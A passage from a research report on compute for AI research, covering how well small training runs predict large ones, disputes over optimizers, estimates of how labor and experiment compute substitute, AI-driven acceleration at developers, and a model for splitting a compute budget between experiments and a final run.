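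Better technique can also make small runs more informative. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs. With standard learning rates, the correlation between small and large models' rankings of datasets was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. With much lower learning rates for the small models, it rose above 0.92. Lourie and colleagues found that careful tuning can reveal regular scaling even in models with 4 million parameters, which many researchers had considered too small. They could not see a scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million.

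### Reinforcement learning

Researchers know less about predicting reinforcement learning. The main study is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts at unseen mathematics problems that the model got right, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

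*R<sub>0</sub>* is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C<sub>mid</sub>* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* is the steepness of the curve. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest of a 100,000-hour run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

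Khatri and colleagues warn that a method can look better in a short run and turn out worse in a long one. In a hypothetical example, two methods start from a pass rate of 0.20 with *B* equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches half its gain at 2,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches half its gain at 8,000. At 2,000 hours the first is ahead by 0.35 to 0.28, but at 100,000 hours the second is ahead by 0.58 to 0.49. The study found this pattern with batch size, where small batches did better at first and larger ones overtook them.

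A trial can predict such reversals only if it runs long enough to show the shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues began with trials of about 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because some methods became unstable beyond that point. They then tested each part of their combined recipe in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the largest run. Even these longer trials could not reliably separate recipes with similar ceilings, since three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02.

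A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports a similar range for extrapolation, with reliable predictions in mathematics up to about twice the fitted compute and more variable ones in coding and planning. All of these forecasts extend a run on a given model. Khatri and colleagues leave for future work how results change with model size and the amount of pretraining.

### The dispute over optimizers

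Optimizers are the best-studied case in which small experiments may mislead. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on a batch of text into changes to its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard, and several newer optimizers, including Muon, were said to reach the same loss with half the compute.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. After careful tuning, the best newer optimizers were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as efficient on the largest. If the decline continued, the advantage would disappear at frontier scale. Many of the original claims for the newer optimizers relied on weak baselines. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Comparing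 optimizers partway through training was also unreliable, because their ranking could change as the learning rate fell toward the end.

Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, found that Muon and two similar optimizers kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To get this result, they worked out how each optimizer's settings should change with model size. With incorrect scaling rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. They suspect that poor settings on the larger models explain the declines other researchers measured. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that differences in tuning AdamW can shift the measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, nearly the whole gap between 1.1 and 1.4. It also offers a rival explanation for the declines, that larger models may learn on their own some of what a better optimizer provides.

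The tuning explanation looks stronger, though it has not been tested at frontier scale. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that several developers have chosen Muon for very large models, including DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and GLM-5. Their choice carries some weight because they had a lot of compute at stake, though it is not a controlled comparison. Small models can also give useful warning of problems at larger scale. The paper's measurements on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters indicate that a numerical shortcut in Muon is accurate enough at that size but would fail in some layers of a frontier model unless developers refined it.

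A small test can exaggerate a gain and hide how it grows with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) finds that about 90 percent of the apparent benefit of a modification to Muon in small models came from comparing it with a badly tuned baseline. The real benefit rose from about 10 to 21 percent of the apparent benefit as models grew eightfold. Gains per training step can also differ from gains in chip time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that, in a type of model that generates images and video, Muon's advantage per step persisted from 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, but its extra calculations partly or fully cancelled the time saved.

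### Failures that appear only in large runs

Some problems do not show up in a small run. Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. If the router keeps sending text to the same experts, the others stop learning.

This happened to Arcee, which develops open models. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the loss in the first few large runs fell as expected and the load was spread fairly evenly across the experts. Later the balance drifted, some experts collapsed and progress stalled. Several fixes helped for a while, but the problem came back. Arcee then made a set of changes, including a new balancing method it had tested only briefly and at very small scale. Another of the changes had no effect because of a software bug.

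*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes sudden jumps in loss during the model's training. The jumps recurred even after the developers returned to an earlier saved copy. They found that it helped both to calculate the router's choices ahead of time from an earlier state of the model and to limit the size of certain internal values. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3's training after 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion words and word fragments.

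A scaling law predicts the loss of a run that goes well, so these failures don't contradict the accurate forecasts. They do affect how long a derisking run needs to be. The trouble at Arcee began after a period of normal training, so a large but short trial might have missed it.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that the most important gains in algorithmic efficiency grow as models get larger. An earlier estimate had found that algorithmic efficiency in language models rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they tested well-known improvements from that period on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old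 design.

They concluded that most of the missing gain came from two innovations whose benefit depends on scale. One was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind current language models. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. By extending the curves, they estimated that it was about 77 times as efficient at compute budgets typical of 2017 and 352 times at those typical of 2023.

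The gain grows because the two curves have different slopes. If the gap above the floor is *aC*<sup>−*α*</sup> for the old method and *bC*<sup>−*β*</sup> for the new one, the new method matches an old run of size *C* with *C/f* of compute, where

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

When the slopes are equal, *f* is the same at every scale, as it seemed to be for most of the improvements they tested. When *β* is larger than *α*, *f* keeps rising with compute.

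The other innovation corrected a mistaken scaling law. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from small models that developers should increase parameters much faster than training data. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at the same rate. The two recipes are similarly efficient at the scale of the original experiments, but the difference grows at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction had increased efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023, and that the two innovations together make up 88 percent of the total gain they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

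The evidence is indirect, and it supports the direction of the Transformer result better than its size. The 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation from experiments on Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to the slope for LSTMs, which few researchers have studied. The reconstructed total is 3,360-fold, well short of the 22,000-fold estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper found little sign that changes in slope had mattered, although it relied on results from many different published models rather than controlled experiments.

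If Gundlach and colleagues are right, their finding is one reason for a pooled program to keep compute for large experiments, because a small test may miss a valuable idea. For example, a method might be only 0.9 times as efficient as the standard one at 10^20 FLOP, but gain half again in relative efficiency with each tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who tested it only at 10^20 FLOP would drop it, even though it would be about twice as efficient as the standard method at 10^22 and nearly seven times as efficient at 10^25.

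The same numbers are also a reason to do a large final run. A program that stops at 10^22 FLOP gets a twofold gain from this method, while one that reaches 10^25 gets a nearly sevenfold gain, so most of the method's benefit depends on having the compute to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists a shortage of training compute among the possible bottlenecks on AI progress. But a large run can only use methods that researchers have already found.

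A gain that depends on scale can show up in small models. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper curve with models thousands of times smaller than current ones. A researcher who tested the imaginary method at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would measure relative efficiencies of 0.9, 1.35 and 2.0 and could see the trend. This is a good reason to test unusual ideas at several sizes, even if that means testing fewer of them. It is not a complete solution, since the scaling law of 2020 also came from tests at several sizes.

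### The extrapolation factor and the price of an experiment

The extrapolation factor, *x*, expresses how far researchers can rely on smaller trials. If a trial with one thousandth of the compute of the biggest current run gives the right answer about that run, *x* is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, introduced it to estimate how researchers' labor and compute combine. They wrote the number of near-frontier experiments a company can do as

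$$E = x\,\frac{K_{res}}{K_{tra}}$$

where *K<sub>res</sub>* is experiment compute and *K<sub>tra</sub>* is the compute of the frontier run. One useful trial therefore takes *K<sub>tra</sub>/x*. The next table applies this to the run of 10^25 FLOP from the earlier example, which took 11 million GPU-hours at $2 each. It assumes the developer has four times as much compute for experiments, or 44 million GPU-hours.

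| *x* | GPU-hours per trial | Cost per trial | Trials the developer can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 million | $22 million | 4 |
| 6 | 1.8 million | $3.7 million | 24 |
| 50 | 220,000 | $440,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | $22,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | $2,200 | 40,000 |

If *x* is 1,000 or more, the developer will probably run out of good ideas before it runs out of chips, and could give up half its experiment compute without much harm, but if *x* is 6, the same cut would leave it with 12 trials.

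These compute figures are for single runs, and an experiment may need many. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But if each small model needs 256 attempts to find good settings, the saving falls to a factor of 256. By their figures, 256 runs at each of the four sizes on their ladder would take about a third as much compute as the billion-parameter run. That is roughly five times the compute of a single run at 268 million parameters, the largest size they used to test the forecast. Tuning adds less compute per experiment when researchers can reuse the settings in many later experiments.

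It also matters whether *x* stays the same as frontier runs grow. Whitfill and Wu treat it as fixed, so when the frontier run is ten times larger, every useful trial needs ten times as much compute. For the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Berg and Ho considered possible, a trial at one thousandth of the scale would use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 4 to 20 times the estimated compute of GPT-4o. If a result is instead reliable once a trial passes some absolute size, such as 10^22 FLOP, *x* rises along with the frontier and the compute needed for a trial stays the same. Some ideas may fit one pattern and some the other. No published experiment has measured how *x* changes at the frontier.

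### How much scale different ideas need

Published studies give a rough idea of *x* for different kinds of research. The ratios below compare the compute of the informative trial with that of the run it was used to predict. The ratios for optimizers and architecture are calculated on the assumption that training data grows in proportion to model size.

| Question | Trial and target | Compute ratio |
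|---|---|---|
| Which training data is better? | Magnusson and colleagues: 150 million to 1 billion parameters | About 50; up to 10,000 on some benchmarks |
| What loss will a fixed recipe reach? | Delphi, in *Meta Models*: 3 × 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP | 333 |
| Which optimizer is better? | Qiu and colleagues: 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters | About 50 |
| Which architecture is better? | Lourie and colleagues: 34 million to 134 million parameters | 16 |
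| Which reinforcement learning method is better? | Khatri and colleagues: 16,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours | About 6 |

The true value of *x* could be higher than these ratios, because each study could check only as far as its largest run. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* cites a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers predicted its performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But *x* could be lower at the frontier, because all the targets in the table are far smaller than current frontier runs. The data study's target used 7 × 10^20 FLOP, and GPT-4o used at least 14,000 times as much.

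Data filtering appears to need the least scale, but other data decisions can be harder to settle with small models. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to reuse a limited set of text. With one dataset, 36 repetitions were better than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters, but 24 were better at 80 million. Lourie and colleagues, who are optimistic about small models, also make an exception for data research. Models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities only if they learned from the same data, so a lower loss after a change of data may not mean a better model.

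The architecture result in the table concerns where to put normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a steady range. The field took nearly three years to settle this question, and Lourie and colleagues recovered the accepted answer with about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. But they already knew the answer, and in one version of their extrapolation the rejected design did better at larger sizes. They preferred the accepted design partly because it was much easier to tune. Small experiments may be enough to judge small changes to a Transformer, but judging a replacement for it could require much larger ones, if the move from LSTMs is a guide.

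The largest gap in the evidence is in reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as writing software over many hours. Khatri and colleagues leave this kind of training to future work, and most of their experiments used math problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers may have better private evidence. A pooled program would have several developers' records of small trials and the large runs that followed, and could use them to estimate *x* for each kind of research before setting a budget.

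## How far algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute

The starvation argument claims that more experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress, and that nothing can replace it, so a shortage of chips would hold research back however many good researchers the program had. The first claim has reasonable support, but it is much less certain whether labor can replace compute. The main attempt to find out produced opposite results depending on how experiments were counted.

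### Elasticity and substitution

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has a simple model of algorithmic progress that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses as one way to represent the process:

$$\text{rate of progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

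*L* is research labor and *K* is the compute used to test researchers' ideas. The exponents are the elasticities, so 1 percent more compute speeds up progress by about 0.45 percent. Halving the compute slows progress by 27 percent, since 0.5^0.45 is 0.73.

An elasticity can also be estimated from spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to maximize research, the elasticity for each input equals its share of the budget. If an extra dollar of chips produced more research than an extra dollar of salaries, the company would move money into chips until the difference disappeared. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If all the rest had paid for experiments, the elasticity for experiment compute would be about 0.67, and halving that compute would cut research effort by 37 percent. Both figures are upper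 limits, because the rest also paid for final runs, and both depend on companies judging correctly what chips are worth to them.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often put it into this function, where *γ* is the weight on compute:

$$F(K,L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

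The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Greenblatt's formula is the case where *σ* equals 1. The next table gives compute and labor equal weight and starts with one unit of each.

| *σ* | Research effort with half the compute | Labor needed to make up the loss | Research effort with ten times the labor |
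|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% | 1.6 times as much | 4.6 times as much |
| 1 | 71% | 2 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 67% | No finite amount is enough | 1.8 times as much |
| 0.1 | 54% | No amount is enough | 1.1 times as much |

Halving the compute reduces research effort in every row, even where labor substitutes very well for compute. The value of *σ* matters much more for a drastic cut than for a moderate one, where it makes only a modest difference unless it is very low. With a tenth of the compute and the same staff, research effort would fall to 46 percent of its old level if *σ* were 2.58 and to 11 percent if it were 0.1.

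### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from the behavior of AI companies. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K_{res}, L)^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the current quality of algorithms and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel.

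They did not need to estimate the whole equation. If a company wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost, its mix of chips and people should follow their relative price:

$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here *H* is the number of human researchers, *w* is their wage and *r* is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher, its *σ* is about 2.58, because 2^2.58 is about 6. If it keeps that ratio the same, its *σ* is zero.

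Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. (The periods they list for the four companies add up to only 25 years.) Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company probably had.

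They then tried a version that replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, *E* = *xK<sub>res</sub>*/*K<sub>tra</sub>*. This adds the compute of the frontier run to the equation:

$$\ln\frac{K_{res}}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln K_{tra} + \text{constant}$$

| Test | *σ*, raw compute | *σ*, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
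| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Chips and researchers look like strong substitutes when the estimate uses raw compute, but like near-perfect complements when it uses near-frontier experiments. The main near-frontier estimate of *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, is negative, which is impossible in the model, but its standard error is 0.18, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

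Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute estimate varies more than that suggests. It falls to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, and a value below 1 means that labor and compute are complements. From 2020 onward, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which does not rule out 1. The finding that labor can replace compute is therefore fragile even before considering how to count experiments.

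### Why the two versions disagree

The same history can produce both answers. In an invented example, wages double over some years, the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, frontier runs become a thousand times larger, and a company comes to use a thousand times as much research compute per researcher. Compute has become 20 times cheaper relative to wages, so the thousandfold increase in research compute per researcher implies a *σ* of ln 1000 / ln 20, or 2.3.

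The implied *σ* is zero when compute is measured in near-frontier experiments. Each experiment now uses a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many experiments per researcher as before, so it has not replaced any of them with labor despite their higher price.

Which version is right depends on whether the compute needed for a useful experiment grows with the frontier run. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know. They consider the data for the raw-compute version better, but they point out that if that version were correct, adding the size of the frontier run to the equation should not change the estimate of *σ*. Adding it changes the estimate completely.

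That would be a good argument for the near-frontier version if the data were stronger. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore always *x*/3. With an *x* of 1,000, DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI in 2024 could each run 333 experiments.

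The near-frontier estimate depends entirely on headcounts, prices and the size of training runs, so it contains no information about changes in the number of experiments. The equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data, but this is less impressive than it looks because training compute appears on both sides. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

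Later evidence also contradicts the assumed ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute. Denain and Wu found that final runs account for a minority of R&D compute, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final runs in 2024, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. The constant in the equation would absorb an error that was the same size throughout the data, but a ratio that changed over time would affect *σ*. At the Allen Institute, experiment compute rose from 0.7 to 4.6 times final-run compute between two generations of models. If commercial developers went through a similar change, neither estimate of *σ* is reliable.

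A more basic problem with using history is that staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency have all recently grown roughly threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, which makes it very hard to tell which input caused the progress. Companies may also have bought chips because larger models worked and investors supplied the money, rather than because the relative price of chips had fallen.

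The dispute matters to a pooled program because the loss from a giant run is very different under the two versions. If a pool of 100 units raises its final run from 10 units to 50, compute for experiments falls from 90 units to 50, a cut of 44 percent. But the number of near-frontier experiments falls by 89 percent, because each one also has to be five times larger. Better algorithms don't restore the number, because they make the final run and the experiments more effective in equal proportion.

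### Evidence that researchers can manage with less

Some important methods needed little compute to invent. One is multi-query attention, which dates from 2019 and reduces the memory a language model needs while it runs. Epoch AI notes that the original tests were mostly on small models, where memory was not much of a constraint, so the benefits were not immediately apparent. Researchers needed larger models to see the method's value, and it later became important in ones such as Google's PaLM.

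Researchers also keep finding improvements at small scale. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, try to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight H100s. They set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. An analysis in the informal *Notes* of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes people's contributions from those of AI agents. The contest shows that a tiny compute budget can support a long series of improvements, though changes that speed up a small run may not improve a large one.

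Successful ideas from small experiments are also a biased sample, because nobody can list the methods that researchers dropped after a small test but that would have worked at a larger scale.

Chinese developers offer another test, since many have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. It lists the difficulty of running experiments among the handicaps of such compute-poor companies. MiniMax and Zhipu AI have still released a series of models, but both are followers. Their success does not show that a pooled program leading the world could manage with a tenth of the experiments, because it would have nobody to copy.

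AI companies have published little on how often a lack of chips holds their researchers back. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, contains some indirect evidence. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that its research as a whole sped up by well under a factor of two. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues that a large gain for individual researchers is consistent with a smaller one for the company, because research needs compute as well as labor. Staff may also have overestimated their own gains, so a compute limit may not explain all of the difference.

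### What AI research agents change

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems did no research work before 2025. The leading developers now use AI agents to write code, run experiments and analyze results. A company can start more copies of an agent much faster than it can hire people, so labor may become plentiful while compute for experiments stays limited.

If labor and experiments are near-perfect complements, abundant labor adds little. In the table above, ten times the labor raises research effort by 8 percent when *σ* is 0.1. Under Greenblatt's formula, the same increase would speed up progress 3.5-fold. Kwa guesses that Anthropic's research will go twice as fast when its researchers become about 3.5 times as productive, which is close to the formula's result for that increase (3.5^0.55, or almost exactly 2).

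Agents might also reduce the compute that a discovery takes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes outperformed human experts. Suppose that one idea in ten works and that a team has enough compute to test 1,000. It will find about 100 that work. Now suppose that agents produce 2,000 ideas, pair them up and choose one of each pair to test. If they pick the working idea 80 percent of the time when only one of the two works, the same 1,000 tests will find about 154. The team has substituted cheap labor for compute, making 54 percent more discoveries with the same chips.

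However, the agents' labor also uses compute. This report counts that compute, called research inference, as part of experiment compute, although it tests nothing by itself. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks agents are worth the chips. But the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.1 to 10 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute any company uses this way.

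Their own assessment is that AI does not yet speed up research enough to sustain an acceleration without growth in other inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their estimates, progress would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent. They then take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points by which Claude models had improved since early 2025:

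$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

That is 9 percent per point, and they consider even this too high. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also thinks it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything four times faster. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

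A shortage of experiment compute could prevent explosive progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if *σ* is below 1, adding AI labor to a fixed stock of chips cannot produce explosive progress unless past discoveries make further ones much easier, a condition they find fairly implausible. Some forecasts leave out this constraint. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of simulations but states that the model does not include shortages of experiment compute.

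### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration

The most direct evidence on agents comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal benchmark scores, training compute records and staff interviews. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it.

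Tadepalli objects that METR's attribution does not account for growth in research compute. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong reason to give them more chips for testing their ideas. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. In Greenblatt's formula, labor accounts for 55 percent of the joint effect when labor and research compute grow at the same rate, so AI's share could be 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent.

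The objection is plausible, but it rests on Anthropic's incentives, and settling it would require the company's records of experiment compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This is some evidence against an imminent shortage of experiment compute, but it does not show that compute is unimportant, because a company that is buying chips quickly may never face the shortage that a giant run would create.

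According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration that requires both a doubling of the pace of progress and a plausible case that AI caused it, rather than extra compute or other inputs. A pooled program would also need to distinguish AI's contribution from that of compute and other inputs to decide whether its next chips should run agents or experiments.

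### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pretraining. All were tested on the same held-out material from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the data for METR. Loss, which measures prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

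This is a striking change, because on an ordinary scaling curve each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Effective compute must have grown much faster than in earlier years, but we can't tell from the losses alone whether larger runs or better methods were responsible. On the curve from the worked forecast in the last section, going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.07. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would do the same, and so would gains of about 3.2-fold in both compute and efficiency. To separate the two, we would need to know each model's training compute. To trace the efficiency gain back to experiments, we would also need records of the research that preceded it.

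*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for the sudden fall in loss that does not require AI agents. It suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, along with compute it had not been able to use well. The comment presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If this is right, the fall in loss reflects steady research that had to wait for a suitable run, so the recent rate of progress is weak evidence of how fast researchers were making discoveries at the time.

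The data has other limits. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. By this measure, OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years in which most of the progress came from post-training. Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A program that judged its research by this measure alone would miss any gains from experiments on post-training.

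### Data and experiments that would settle the question

Companies already have some of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the share of R&D spending on each input, and direct measures of what AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances. Published estimates of efficiency growth are especially poor. They range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole training process, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they distribute compute, and suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially.

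Measuring the causal effect of experiment compute would require varying it deliberately, because even better records would show only what companies chose to do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomized amounts of labor and experiment compute, and Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomized trials. In the simplest design, some teams would get a standard budget, some more people, some more chips, and some more of both. At the end, the organizers would train models with each team's recipe and measure the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

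The differences between budgets would have to be large. With equal weights on the inputs, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 47 percent if *σ* is 2.58 and by 41 percent if it is 1. Results vary so much between teams that detecting this difference could take hundreds of them. A tenfold increase in compute raises research effort 4.6-fold if *σ* is 2.58 and 3.2-fold if it is 1, so the experiment would need only about a hundredth as many teams.

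Varying the size of the model that each team is trying to improve would also help, because Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on its effect. Suppose half the teams look for a better recipe for a run of 10^22 FLOP and the other half for a run of 10^24, with the same staff and the same chips. Both groups should make similar progress if raw compute is what matters, but the teams working on the larger run should make much less if progress depends on near-frontier experiments. The final measurements would have to be made at the full target size, which would make this the most expensive part of the study.

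Cunningham and colleagues propose two cheaper substitutes. One is to use AI agents in place of human researchers, since an experimenter can assign any number of identical agents to a team. But agents may not represent human researchers well. METR (2026) thinks it plausible that agents can solve textbook research problems without being able to improve highly optimized frontier methods. The other is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers of 1.4, 1.4 and 2 times would imply a *σ* near 1, while answers of 1.1, 1.1 and 2 would imply that researchers and compute are strong complements. These would only be opinions, but a pooled program could collect them from managers at several former rivals within weeks, before it committed its chips to a giant run.

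## How to calculate a sensible split

A program with good estimates of what experiments are worth would still need a way to turn them into a budget. The model below does this with one unknown number. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and is most useful for showing what the split depends on.

### The basic model

A program has a fixed amount of R&D compute, *C*. It uses *E* for experiments and the rest, *T*, for one final run. Effective compute is *M*, and algorithmic efficiency, *A*, grows as a power of experiment compute:

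$$M = A\,T, \qquad A = kE^{e}, \qquad E + T = C$$

The constant *k* does not affect the split. The exponent *e* is an elasticity, meaning that 1 percent more experiment compute raises algorithmic efficiency by about *e* percent. It applies to the level of efficiency that researchers have reached when the final run starts, whereas the elasticities in the last section applied to the speed of research.

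Moving one GPU-hour from the final run to experiments raises *A* by a fraction *e*/*E* and lowers *T* by a fraction 1/*T*. The program should keep moving compute until the two are equal:

$$\frac{e}{E} = \frac{1}{C-E} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{E}{C} = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

Experiments should therefore get *e* times as much compute as the final run. The best share for experiments is one third of the total when *e* is 0.5 and one half when *e* is 1. These proportions are the same for a budget of any size.

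The next table shows the effective compute that different splits would give, as a percentage of the best attainable.

| Experiment share | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 74% | 36% | 6% |
| 33% | 100% | 89% | 50% |
| 50% | 92% | 100% | 84% |
| 67% | 71% | 89% | 100% |
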